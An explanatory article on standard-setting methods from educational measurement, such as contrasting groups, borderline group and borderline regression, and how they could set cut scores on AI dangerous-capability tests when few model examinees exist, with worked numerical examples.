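# Setting AI capability cut scores from reference groups when almost no examinees exist

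## Pass marks set from people, and the shortage of AI examinees

A cut score is the lowest test score that puts an examinee in the higher of two categories, such as pass rather than fail or proficient rather than basic. School systems and licensing bodies have set cut scores for decades, and a branch of educational measurement called standard setting studies how to do it. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have faced a similar task. They test new models for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as making a biological weapon, and must decide what score means a model needs stronger safeguards. One well-tried method of setting a cut score starts from examinees whose competence has already been judged. Such examinees are plentiful among people, but there are hardly any among AI models.

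### What a cut score is

Standard setters distinguish a performance standard from a passing score. Cizek, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, a 1996 teaching text, takes this distinction from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. The performance standard describes in words the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose. The passing score is the point on the score scale that puts that description into practice. Choosing that point takes judgement as well as arithmetic. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide from the American testing organisation ETS (the Educational Testing Service), deny that there is any "true" cut score for perfect judges to discover. Equally able and well-trained judges will differ, and the cut score reflects their combined opinion.

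Gene Glass argued in 1978 that attempts to set standards were either blatantly arbitrary or derived from arbitrary premises. His opponents answered that a judgement need not be capricious. Cizek, drawing an analogy with due process in law, defines standard setting as following a prescribed, rational system of rules that produces a number. That seems a fair defence of school examinations, where the results of a few thousand pupils will soon show whether a pass mark is silly, but it is weaker where few results exist to check the number against.

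Any cut score will put some examinees on the wrong side, and moving it to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Zieky and Perie give the example of airline pilots, where passing someone who deserves to fail is clearly the worse mistake. On a test of dangerous capability, the higher category is the dangerous one, so setting the cut score too high is usually worse. A dangerous model could then be released with weak safeguards, and the public would bear most of the harm. A cut score that is too low makes the developer pay for protections that a harmless model does not need.

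### Judging the questions or judging the test-takers

Cizek, following the measurement specialist Richard Jaeger, divides the common methods into test-centred and examinee-centred. In a test-centred method, judges read the questions and imagine an examinee who is only just good enough. In the best-known version, which William Angoff described in 1971, each judge estimates the probability that this examinee would answer each question correctly. The sum of those probabilities is the judge's cut score, and the organisers average the cut scores across judges. Nobody needs to have taken the test. An examinee-centred method sets the cut score from the scores of real test-takers whose competence somebody has judged separately. The reference group is the test-takers whose category the standard setters treat as known and whose scores they use to place the cut.

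The contrasting-groups method sets the cut score where it best separates the scores of a competent group from those of an incompetent one. Ronald Berk described a forerunner in 1976. He proposed testing students who had received effective instruction in the material and students who had not, then finding the score that sorted the two groups with the fewest mistakes. In their 1982 manual *Passing Scores*, Samuel Livingston and Michael Zieky of ETS instead used people who know the test-takers' skills to judge each one qualified or unqualified. An obvious cut score is the one at which qualified and unqualified test-takers are equally common. Zieky and Perie, who reprint much of that manual, consider the method's theoretical rationale the strongest of any they cover, and the method the only one that lets the user estimate how often each kind of error will happen. But the method depends on sorting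 people correctly, and Cizek warns that assignments to "known" groups are fallible and need as much scrutiny as the test itself.

The borderline-group method needs only one group. Zieky and Livingston proposed it in a 1977 ETS manual, and it appears again in the 1982 manual. Judges identify actual test-takers whose skills are borderline, not quite adequate but not really inadequate, and the cut score is the median of their scores. The median suits the purpose because it is little affected by very high or very low scores, which probably come from people who did not belong in the group. This method is the easier one to run and explain, but borderline people are usually a small share of all test-takers, and judges may have difficulty recognising them. Jaeger also noticed that judges tend to put people in the borderline group when they know too little about them to place them.

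Both methods depend on the quality of the judgements. Livingston and Zieky say that judges must be qualified, must judge the skills the test measures as they stood at the time of testing, and must give their true opinion, with no personal incentive to be strict or lenient. Their manual also strongly recommends that judges not see the test scores until they have finished, because otherwise the first few scores become the standard for the rest.

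Examinee-centred methods are worth considering even when examinees are scarce, because the alternative, judging the questions, needs no examinees but has weaknesses of its own. Zieky and Perie recommend it when good judgements about people are not available, but say the user should compare the result with real test scores and be ready to compromise, because the judges are guessing how a hypothetical person would behave. Shepard and colleagues went further in a 1993 report for the National Academy of Education, calling the Angoff procedure "fundamentally flawed", partly on evidence that judges could not form a steady picture of a borderline student. Cizek noted in 1996 that these criticisms had received little empirical study. Teachers have at least met borderline students, but it is harder to see what experience a judge would draw on to imagine an AI model that is only just dangerous.

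### Danger thresholds in words

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in words by a developer or government, at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. In Kane's terms, it is a performance standard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at High must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical must also have them during development.

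Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. The wording of CB-1 below follows the web page *CB Threat Models*, which restates Anthropic's definitions. The wording of CB-2 follows *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' online record of companies' terms.

| Threshold | Field | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Biology and chemistry | Give "novices" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
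| OpenAI, Critical | Biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat; or, with tools and equipment, complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
| OpenAI, High | Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
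| OpenAI, Critical | Cybersecurity | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and develop working exploits without human intervention; or devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
| OpenAI, High | AI self-improvement | Have the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
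| OpenAI, Critical | AI self-improvement | Work as a superhuman research scientist; or produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Chemistry and biology | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
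| Anthropic, CB-2 | Chemistry and biology | Substitute for world-leading specialist expertise in developing novel weapons from start to finish |

An evaluator can't work out from this wording what score on a 300-question virology test would be alarming. "Meaningful", "significantly" and "many" are matters of degree, and so is ability, so the line has to go somewhere along a continuum. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and CB-1 both concern what a person can do with the model that they could not do without it, rather than a property of the model alone. Researchers call this improvement uplift and usually measure it against the same task done with only the internet, which differs slightly from OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools.

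Developers also change the wording of their thresholds. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. According to ConductAtlas, the earlier text was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic described the new text as a clarification, and perhaps it is. But a test score showing that a model could assist such a team need not show that it could replace a world-leading specialist, so anyone who had set a cut score for the old wording would have to justify it again. OpenAI also announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would develop its framework further.

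Developers attach test scores to these verbal definitions because observing the dangerous event directly would mean letting a novice try to build the weapon. Developers also release models too often to investigate each one at length, so OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers before deployment. For each test, it sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score that counts as evidence, but not proof, that the model has reached a capability threshold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results with other evidence and can order deeper studies. Setting the score beforehand matters because the temptation to reinterpret a result will be greatest when a finished model is waiting for release.

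Indicative thresholds are only evidence, but if a model stays below all of them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. A threshold set too high can therefore end the inquiry before anyone examines the model more closely.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September 2026, describes thresholds set in ways that resemble both families of method. For several laboratory-troubleshooting tests, OpenAI took its indicative threshold from the scores of human experts who had answered the same questions. It had no such scores to cite for three new tests aimed at the Critical level in biology. In one of these, the model must predict how mutations change the way a human protein works. OpenAI preliminarily set the mark at 0.60, where 1 is perfect prediction, based on internal discussion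 and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called the choice "difficult". This approach resembles judging the questions, though the card does not describe a formal procedure like Angoff's.

### Too few examinees

Examinee-centred methods assume that there are many examinees and that judges know their work well. A school district might have 4,000 pupils, half of them competent in arithmetic, and teachers who have watched them all work for a year. The contrasting-groups method would then have 2,000 pupils in each group. Even if only one pupil in twenty were borderline, the borderline-group method would have 200. Zieky and Perie suggest at least 100 students in each performance level as a reasonable goal, though not a strict rule, and add that the total must be far larger when one level is rare. If one AI model in twenty were past a danger threshold, finding 100 of them would take 2,000 models.

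There are far fewer frontier AI models, meaning the most capable at a given time, than that, and many of them are versions of one another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with the same underlying weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The public one, Fable 5, has extra safeguards. Counting the two as separate examinees would be like counting one pupil twice. Other models are smaller or adjusted copies of a parent model. They may score differently from the parent, but they are not independent draws from a population, as another pupil would be.

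Until recently, one of the two groups, models above the threshold, was empty. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. Developers have since designated some models as above a threshold. One is Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identifies as the first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

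More designations would solve only part of the problem, because Livingston and Zieky's four conditions are hard to meet here. The judge is often the developer, who has a commercial interest in the answer. The judgement also often depends on the test itself. If a developer consults a model's test scores when designating it, the designation is not independent evidence of where the cut score belongs.

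There are three ways to deal with the shortage. One is to set the cut score by comparing existing models that developers have designated with clearly weaker ones, and to accept wide uncertainty about where it falls. This has the advantage of using AI examinees rather than people, but it is unclear how much a handful of related models can establish.

Another option is to have humans take the test in the models' place, with experts as the competent group and novices as the incompetent one. Enough people are available, and outsiders can check their qualifications. OpenAI already does half of this when it uses an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on a test that it also gives to models. But a score may not mean the same thing for both. A virologist who answers troubleshooting questions well can probably also do the laboratory work, whereas a model might have learnt the answers from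 text and be of little use to a beginner in the laboratory.

The third way uses people to classify the models rather than to stand in for them. In an uplift trial, researchers compare people with access to AI models to people without it on the same task. If novices with a given model do much better than novices with the internet alone, the researchers have grounds, independent of the model's test score, for placing it in the higher group. Of the three ways, this comes closest to the separate judgement that the ETS manuals require, and it measures something close to what High and CB-1 describe. However, it does not increase the number of models, and a trial that tests one model adds only one examinee to the reference group.

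## Contrasting groups: from classification to cut score

The contrasting-groups method derives a cut score from test scores by the same steps whether the examinees are pupils, virologists or AI models, but the steps are easiest to follow in a school example. Below, "competent" means belonging in the higher category, so on a test of dangerous capability the competent examinees are the dangerous ones.

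### Sorting the examinees

The organisers begin by choosing judges. According to the 1982 ETS manual that Zieky and Perie reprint, a judge must know both what each examinee can do and what level of skill a person who passes ought to have. Many people know only one of these. If a school's maths teacher knows the pupils but not what a technical course will demand of them, the organisers can explain the required level. They can also use the course instructor, who has never met the pupils, by letting the instructor watch them work. Judges of X-ray technologists, for instance, could observe the procedure and inspect some of the pictures. Sometimes examinees can judge themselves. An instructor might give a maths test at the start of a course and, once the students have had to use the maths, ask them whether their skills were adequate when they began.

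Next, the judges agree on what competent and incompetent performance look like, and on what to ignore. A teacher rating English composition can easily start rewarding neat handwriting or punctual homework. The judges also need a rule for doubtful cases. Shepard, in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (1980), describes a version of the method in which teachers name only the pupils who have clearly mastered the material or clearly have not, and the calculation excludes the rest.

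The judges then classify the examinees without seeing their scores, and leave out anyone whose work they don't know well enough. They judge skills as they stood at the time of testing. The manual makes one exception, for tests meant to predict later success, where the judges should wait and see who succeeds.

A school district may have too many pupils for teachers to judge them all. If the pupils have already taken the test, the manual recommends choosing a sample spread evenly over the range where the cut score might fall, such as ten pupils from each five-point band of a 100-question test. The pupils chosen in each band must be typical of everyone in that band.

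Berk's forerunner of the method compared instructed with uninstructed students and used no judges. Shepard thought this only hid the judgement, because somebody still has to decide that the instruction was effective. The cut score also depends on how little the uninstructed students knew and how long the others had studied. Medical educators often take a similar short cut by comparing novices with experienced doctors, but a score that separates these groups does not necessarily show who is ready to practise. *Setting proficiency standards for simulation-based mastery learning of short antegrade femoral nail* (2024) used this approach to set a pass mark of 91 per cent on a simulator for hip-fracture surgery. It nevertheless repeats an earlier concern that such pass marks are too low to show when a novice is ready to operate on patients under supervision.

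Judges can also classify the test responses instead of the people who gave them. They might read each pupil's essay, or listen to a recording of a music student playing, and call the performance adequate or inadequate, still without knowing what score it received. This guarantees that they judge the skill the test captured, on the day of the test, but their judgement no longer adds evidence from outside the test. If the essay questions are a poor guide to how well someone writes at work, judges who read only those essays won't find out. The method also suits multiple-choice tests poorly, because the responses give judges hardly anything to evaluate.

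### From two groups to one number

The organisers then work out what share of the examinees at each score the judges called competent. This share should rise steadily with the score, but it goes up and down when there are only a few examinees at each score. Suppose the judges called 3 of the 6 pupils who scored 55 competent, 1 of the 4 who scored 56, and 6 of the 10 who scored 57. The share falls from 50% to 25% and then rises to 60%, but a pupil's actual chance of being competent is unlikely to dip at 56.

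Smoothing removes such dips by using the neighbouring scores. One way is to draw a curve by eye as close to the points as possible, and another is to replace each share with the average of itself and its two neighbours. For the pupils who scored 56, the average of 50, 25 and 60 per cent is 45 per cent. Pooling the pupils at the three scores is better, because scores with more pupils then count for more. Of the 20 pooled pupils, 10 are competent, or 50 per cent. The methods can give slightly different cut scores, so the manual suggests choosing one before collecting the data, so that nobody can accuse the organisers of picking the method that gave the answer they wanted.

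The usual cut score is the score at which the smoothed share is 50 per cent. Examinees who score above it are more likely to be competent than incompetent.

The organisers can also set the cut score graphically, by drawing each group's score distribution on the same axes and taking the score where the two curves cross. Shepard notes that this choice minimises the total number of classification errors. That holds if the height of each curve reflects the number of people in the group. Many studies draw the curves from each group's mean and standard deviation alone, as *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training* (2025) did for a procedure that delivers a lung drug to newborns. These curves don't reflect group size, so using their crossing point amounts to treating the groups as equally large.

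When the groups differ greatly in size, a cut score that gives them similar error rates may not minimise the total number of mistakes. *Using a novel virtual-reality simulator to assess performance in lumbar puncture* (2023) compared 73 novices with 19 experienced physicians and set the pass mark at 16 points. About 30 per cent of the novices (22 people) passed and 26 per cent of the physicians (5 people) failed. Minimising total mistakes would probably have required a higher mark.

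Using the crossing point as the cut score also requires two distributions that cross at a single, clear point. Fotouhi, Mosher and McCloy (1992), in *Examining Operational Measures of Performance and Developing Methods for Determining Competency Levels*, a review for the US Air Force, warn that this rarely happens and describe statistical substitutes. A linear discriminant function, which finds the best single dividing score, suits two groups with normal (bell-shaped) distributions and the same spread. A quadratic version suits normal distributions with different spreads, and there are other methods for distributions that aren't normal. Two normal curves with different spreads generally cross twice, so the analyst has to check that the crossing used as the cut score lies between the two means.

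Logistic regression, now a common choice, fits an S-shaped curve to the probability that an examinee is competent, given their score. The cut score is again the point where the curve reaches 50 per cent. This method smooths the data and sets the cut score in one step, using every examinee, including those far from the cut. Cizek lists other procedures, based on the proportion of competent people in the population or on how serious different errors are, but noted in 1996 that hardly anyone had compared their merits.

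### An example with invented scores

Suppose that incompetent examinees average 45 on a 100-point test and competent ones average 70. Each group has 50 examinees, and its scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Because the groups are equal in size and spread, the curves cross halfway between the means, at 57.5. That is 1.25 standard deviations from either mean, so a cut score there would misclassify about 11 per cent of each group.

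That 11 per cent comes from the theoretical curve, not from a count of people. Jørgensen, Konge and Subhi (2018), in *Contrasting groups' standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies*, recommend calculating error rates this way in medical education, where studies often include only a few experts and one unusual score can change the count considerably. The calculation's accuracy depends on scores being normally distributed, which a few experts' scores can't confirm.

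When the groups differ in size, the cut score moves. At any score, the number of incompetent examinees is proportional to the size of their group multiplied by the height of their curve, and the same goes for the competent ones. The cut score is where these two products are equal. Writing out the normal curves and taking logarithms turns that condition into a simple formula:

cut = midpoint of the means + (variance / difference in means) × ln(number incompetent / number competent)

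Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, which is zero when the groups are equal, leaving only the midpoint. The variance is the standard deviation squared, or 100, and the difference in means is 25, so the logarithm is multiplied by 4.

With 20 incompetent and 80 competent examinees, the logarithm of 20/80 is about −1.39, and the cut score falls by 5.5 points to about 52. With 30 incompetent examinees and 1 competent examinee, the logarithm of 30 is 3.4, and the cut score rises by 13.6 points to about 71. The table shows the percentage of examinees at each score who are competent.

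| Score | 50 incompetent, 50 competent | 20 incompetent, 80 competent | 30 incompetent, 1 competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4 | 15 | under 1 |
| 50 | 13 | 38 | under 1 |
| 55 | 35 | 68 | 2 |
| 60 | 65 | 88 | 6 |
| 65 | 87 | 96 | 18 |
| 70 | 96 | 99 | 43 |
| 75 | 99 | over 99 | 73 |
| **Cut score** | **57.5** | **52** | **71** |

A cut score of 71 is above the competent group's mean, and more than half of competent examinees would fall below it. The test and the examinees' abilities are the same across the columns.

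### Why scarcity moves the cut, and how to correct it

The 50 per cent rule minimises the number of mistakes in the group at hand. When 30 of 31 examinees are incompetent, nearly all the possible mistakes are passes for incompetent examinees, so the way to avoid most mistakes is to raise the cut score. At 57.5, about three of the 30 would pass by mistake. At 71 almost none would, and although the one competent examinee would probably fail, there would be fewer mistakes in total.

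A 50 per cent cut score is a poor choice if missing a competent examinee is much the worse mistake, as it usually is when competent means dangerous. The manual adjusts the percentage when one mistake is worse than the other. If passing an unqualified person is twice as bad as failing a qualified one, the cut score should be where qualified people outnumber unqualified ones by two to one, at 67 per cent. If it is three times as bad, the right share is 75 per cent. The share can also go below 50 per cent, for example when failing sends a student to an expensive remedial course. For people who find it hard to say how much worse one mistake is, the manual suggests imagining 100 people, 50 qualified and 50 not, whom they must either all pass or all fail. They then vary the mix until they can't decide, and use the share of qualified people at that point.

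In the formula, the seriousness of each error and the size of each group affect the cut score in the same way. Treating it as twice as bad to pass an incompetent examinee raises the cut score by 4 × ln 2, or 2.8 points, and so does doubling the number of incompetent examinees. So a developer who applied the 50 per cent rule to 30 harmless models and 1 dangerous one would get the same cut score as someone who had equal groups and considered a false alarm thirty times as bad as a missed danger. Hardly anybody would openly defend that weighting, but a developer could easily adopt it by accident.

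A lopsided ratio can be accurate. If four fifths of a district's pupils are competent, a pupil with a score of 55 probably is too, and failing that pupil would probably be a mistake. The ratio misleads when it results from how the organisers found their examinees. Sampling by score, as the manual recommends, avoids this problem because each score band keeps the same share of competent pupils as that band has in the whole district. But an organiser who samples by category, gathering every available expert and then whichever novices turn up, unintentionally sets the ratio and so partly determines the cut score. The ratio among past AI models is also a poor guide to the next model, which will often be more capable than most of them.

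The organisers can correct for this by stating a ratio of competent to other examinees and weighting the examinees to match it. To treat the two groups as equal in the example, they count the one competent examinee 30 times, and the cut score returns to 57.5. If they expect one in ten future examinees to be competent, they count that examinee three and a third times, and the cut score is about 66. If they used logistic regression, they can shift the cut score directly, by the change in the logarithm of the ratio divided by the slope of the fitted curve. It is best to state the ratio and the relative seriousness of the two errors separately, because a reader can't recover either from the final number. Weighting doesn't reduce sampling error, because the one competent examinee is still the only evidence of how competent examinees score.

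### When the sorting is wrong

So far the example has assumed that every examinee is in the right group. If judges instead misplace one examinee in ten at random, at the same rate in both directions and regardless of score, the share they call competent still passes 50 per cent at the same score. However, the curve is flatter, so that score is harder to locate.

Mistakes in one direction do move the cut score. If the judges in the equal-groups example never call an incompetent examinee competent but call one in five competent examinees incompetent, the cut score rises from 57.5 to about 59.5. If they misclassify two in five competent examinees, it rises to about 64. If they misclassify more than half, there is no score at which they call half the examinees competent, so the method gives no answer. Shepard made the same point about strict judges, who raise the standard by classifying marginal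 students as non-masters. Telling judges to discard marginal cases doesn't solve the problem, because they may disagree about who is marginal or discard more from one group than from the other. On a danger test, the corresponding bias would be a reluctance to call any model dangerous.

Classification errors have a larger effect when a group is small. If a competent group's only member scored 70 and judges wrongly add an examinee who scored 45, the group's mean drops to 57.5. Even with the groups weighted equally, the midpoint between their means falls by about six points, to roughly 51.

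Shepard reports that the method failed completely when Koffler used it to set a standard for New Jersey's 11th-grade mathematics test. Pupils whom teachers classed as masters and non-masters had scores that overlapped so much that everybody passed under the calculated standard. One possible explanation was that the weakest pupils had already dropped out of school, so the remaining "non-masters" were pupils who would have looked marginal in a lower grade. The formula can easily produce this result when the group means are close. If they are only 5 points apart, at 60 and 65, the logarithm is multiplied by 20 instead of 4. With nine masters for every non-master, the cut score would then be about 19, which virtually every pupil would beat.

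Judges who know the scores cause a different problem, because the result looks better than it should. Suppose a judge privately believes that 65 is a good score and calls everyone above it competent. The two groups then separate perfectly at 65, and the method returns 65 with no errors. It would return 50 or 80 just as cleanly if the judge had started with that guess, so the result only repeats the judge's opinion. Very clean separation between groups can therefore be a reason to ask how the judges sorted the examinees.

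Keeping the score sheet from the judges is necessary, but it may not be enough. Fotouhi and colleagues point out that judges who know people well are more prone to halo error, in which a good general impression influences the rating of a particular skill. They cite several studies in which training reduced this error. Independence can also fail when the judgement and the score draw on the same evidence. New Hampshire ran a school assessment programme in which each pupil's score was the average of the year's main classroom assessments. Evans (2023) explains in *Applying a Contrasting Groups Standard Setting Methodology to a Large-Scale Performance Assessment* that the teachers who classified the pupils were to consider everything they knew of the year's work, including classroom assessments. The teachers were well informed, but they were to some extent judging the same work twice, so agreement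 between their classifications and the scores is weaker evidence than it would be if someone else had marked the work.

### How the method has fared in schools

In 1980, Shepard gave the method qualified support. She compared it to known-groups validation, in which psychologists check a personality test by seeing whether it distinguishes people with different clinical diagnoses. Similarly, a good cut score should distinguish people whom others already recognise as competent. This was an advantage over judging the questions, which could produce obviously wrong standards. She quoted a group of testing specialists whose expert committees often set levels that would have failed more than half the candidates, even though all the candidates had finished accredited programmes and supervised field work. But she didn't think contrasting groups removed the arbitrariness of standard setting, because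 the crossing point could vary greatly with the judges' definition of mastery.

Livingston and Zieky (1983), in *A Comparative Study of Standard-Setting Methods*, compared the methods in eight schools, using ETS's basic skills tests in reading and mathematics. Every school used both the contrasting-groups and the borderline-group method. Four schools also used the Angoff method, and the other four used Nedelsky's. In Nedelsky's method, judges cross out the wrong answers that a barely competent pupil would recognise as wrong and assume that the pupil guesses among the remaining answers. Bontempo, Marks and Karabatsos (1998), in *A Meta-Analytic Assessment Of Empirical Differences In Standard Setting Procedures*, report that these were middle schools, and that each had one group of three to five judges for reading and another for mathematics.

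The two examinee-centred methods gave similar cut scores where teachers had classified roughly equal numbers of pupils as masters and non-masters. Where the numbers were unequal, the contrasting-groups cut score differed more from the borderline-group one. This would be expected from the formula, because the median score of a borderline group doesn't depend on how many pupils are above or below that group. The Angoff and Nedelsky methods gave inconsistent results from school to school. Passing scores were also higher at schools with abler pupils, perhaps because the judges based their idea of adequate work on the pupils they knew. Livingston and Zieky concluded that people who set passing scores should use the scores of real test-takers whenever possible.

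Their advice is sensible, but eight schools with a handful of judges each are too few to show that one method is generally more accurate, and there was no true cut score to compare the results with. Later evidence suggests that the choice of method matters less than how people carry it out. Bontempo and colleagues pooled more than ninety comparisons from ten studies, including this one. In the analysis they considered better suited to such varied studies, the contrasting-groups and Angoff methods didn't differ significantly on average, and cut scores varied at least as much within a method as between methods. They caution that ten studies are few and their analysis had little statistical power.

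Evans describes a much larger application, the New Hampshire programme, which ran from 2014 to 2019 and at its largest included about 10,000 pupils in 13 districts. Teachers placed each pupil in one of four levels by matching the pupil's work to written descriptions. Analysts then used logistic regression to find the three cut scores between the levels, separately for every district, grade and subject. They repeated this every year because each district had its own assessments and scale.

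Some of the difficulties came from the teachers' judgements. Teachers in some schools avoided the lowest level because they thought it reflected badly on them, and avoided the highest because they wrongly believed it was only for pupils doing work above their grade. The organisers rewrote the descriptions and gave teachers more training. Other difficulties arose in small rural districts, which might have only five to ten pupils in a grade, and in some high-performing districts, where nearly all the pupils were at similar levels. In these districts, the regression often failed to produce a usable answer, or implied that pupils with higher scores were less likely to be in the higher level.

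For these cases the analysts wrote fallback rules and recorded where they applied them. If only the middle cut score was missing, they put it halfway between the other two. If the top level's cut score was missing, they set it at the highest score the scale allowed. In a school report, this means hardly any pupil reaches the top level until there is evidence of where it begins. On a test of dangerous capability, where the top level has too few examinees, the same rule would clear almost every model by placing it below that level.

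## The borderline group and borderline regression

When one of the contrasting groups is nearly empty, standard setters can use the borderline-group method, which needs only examinees on the edge of competence. Borderline regression can estimate the cut score even when no examinee is borderline, but it requires stronger assumptions.

### Finding borderline examinees

The organisers choose judges as they would for contrasting groups, but the judges must also agree on a description of borderline skill. Zieky and Perie put the border at the point where the best performer who deserves to fail is indistinguishable from the worst performer who deserves to pass. Thinking about a typical member of either category doesn't help to find that point. Each judge then names examinees who fit the borderline description, without seeing their scores. The judges don't have to consider everybody, or even a representative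 sample, so this is much less work than sorting a whole year group. The organisers look up the scores of the people named, or test them if they haven't taken the test, and set the cut score at the median. About half the borderline group will pass, which seems fair for people on the border between passing and failing.

Suppose the judges name seven examinees, who scored 48, 50, 51, 52, 54, 55 and 57. The median is 52. Suppose they also name three people whose work they hardly know, and these three scored 71, 74 and 80. The median rises to 54.5, while the mean rises from about 52 to about 59. The median reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it, because all three mistakes are in the same direction.

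Zieky and Perie say the borderline group method is working well if the borderline scores cluster together, and badly if they are spread over much of the scale. A wide spread can mean that the judges included people they found hard to assess, judged something the test doesn't measure, or used different standards. But this check needs a fair number of scores, since three borderline examinees can easily score alike by chance.

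### When "borderline" means "not sure"

Judges are usually told to leave out examinees they are unfamiliar with, but that doesn't help a judge who has watched a whole performance closely and still can't decide. Many examinations tell that judge to use the borderline grade. *Two-point regression standard setting* (Lunn, Harrison and McLachlan, 2026) describes medical examinations in which the borderline grade is for performances about which the examiner has "genuine uncertainty", though the candidate is probably just able to do the task. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training*, a 2026 review of South African practice, reports that the middle grade can be labelled "borderline/not sure".

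Shulruf, Adelstein and colleagues (2018), in *Borderline grades in high stakes clinical examinations*, argue that a borderline grade reflects the examiner's indecision rather than a level of performance. In their view, every candidate either passes or fails, and the examiner lacks the information to tell which. At their medical school in Sydney, they resolved each borderline grade by comparing the difficulty of the item with the student's results on similar items. Slightly more than half of the borderline grades became fails.

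This argument probably goes too far, because ability is continuous and some people are close to the line. But if the instructions define a borderline grade as the examiner being unsure, the borderline group will contain many clearly competent and clearly incompetent people whom the examiner couldn't judge. The group's median score then depends on how many of each it contains, and the method was supposed to avoid this dependence on group size.

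### When hardly anyone is borderline

Shulruf and colleagues analysed 14,634 grades, of which 687 (4.7 per cent) were borderline. Each grade was for a single item, not a whole candidate. But if examinees were borderline at the same rate, a group of 20 would contain about one borderline examinee on average, and would have a nearly 40 per cent chance of containing none.

The borderline group method can't produce a cut score when no examinee is borderline. Chan and Tan (2023), in *Comparing the Borderline Group Method with the Borderline Regression Method*, describe a Malaysian examination for family doctors in which the organisers used a version of the Angoff method for any task with no borderline candidates. They therefore relied on guesses about a hypothetical candidate.

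A small borderline group can also give a biased cut score. Most medical students are competent, so the borderline ones are in the thin lower tail of the scores, with more of them towards the top of the borderline range than the bottom. This pushes their median score up. *Comparing the cut score for the borderline group method and borderline regression method* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) suggests this happened in an examination of 107 Korean students. The two methods differed by 2.86 points on the task with the smallest borderline group, about 17 students, but by only 0.20 on the task with the largest. The evidence is weak, since scores on the task with the smallest group were also unusually spread out. If the explanation is right, the bias should run the other way for AI models. Most are below the danger thresholds, so borderline models would be in the upper tail and the cut score would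 be slightly too low.

### Fitting a line through everyone

Borderline regression uses all the examinees. Medical schools developed it for the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates go round a circuit of short tasks called stations. At one station, a candidate might question an actor playing a patient with abdominal pain. An examiner watches and records both a score, based on a checklist or a set of skills, and an overall grade for the performance.

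After the examination, the organisers plot the candidates' scores at each station against their grades and fit a straight line. The station's cut score is the score the line predicts for the borderline grade, and the cut score for the whole examination is the sum of the station cut scores. Britain's General Medical Council has used the method since 2016 in a test for doctors who qualified abroad. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020) report in *Setting defensible standards in small cohort OSCEs* that this test has 18 stations and takes 30 to 35 candidates a day. The grades are 0 for unsatisfactory, 1 for borderline, 2 for satisfactory and 3 for good.

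In an invented example with five candidates, two fail (grade 0), nobody is borderline (grade 1), two pass (grade 2), and one is good (grade 3). Their average grade is 1.4 and their average score is 54.8.

| Grade | Score | Grade minus average | Score minus average | Product of the two differences | Grade difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | −1.4 | −14.8 | 20.72 | 1.96 |
| 0 | 44 | −1.4 | −10.8 | 15.12 | 1.96 |
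| 2 | 58 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.92 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 62 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 4.32 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 70 | 1.6 | 15.2 | 24.32 | 2.56 |
| **Total** | | | | **66.4** | **7.2** |

The slope of the line is the total of the products divided by the total of the squares, 66.4 / 7.2, or about 9.2 points per grade. The line passes through the average grade and average score, so its height at grade 0 is 54.8 − 9.2 × 1.4, or about 41.9. The cut score is the line's height at grade 1, which is 41.9 + 9.2, or 51.1.

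Because the line follows the average score at each grade, the cut score doesn't systematically rise or fall with the number of candidates at each grade. In the contrasting-groups example with 30 incompetent examinees averaging 45, if the one competent examinee scores 70, exactly the competent average, the 50 per cent rule still puts the cut score at about 71. Borderline regression, with the 30 at grade 0 and the one at grade 2, draws a line from 45 to 70 and puts the cut score at 57.5, the same as for equal groups. But this result depends heavily on the one competent examinee. If that examinee had scored 80, the cut score would have been 62.5.

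### What the line assumes

Numbering the grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the step from fail to borderline equals the step from borderline to pass, although grades only put performances in order. McGown, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Is the assumption of equal distances between global assessment categories used in borderline regression valid?* They asked examiners at two British medical schools to place typical candidates on a slider from 0, a typical fail, to 1, a typical excellent performance. With equal steps, a borderline pass would be at 0.25. On average, the 117 examiners whose answers counted put it at 0.33, a clear pass at 0.55 and a good performance at 0.77, so they judged the step from fail to borderline pass to be the biggest.

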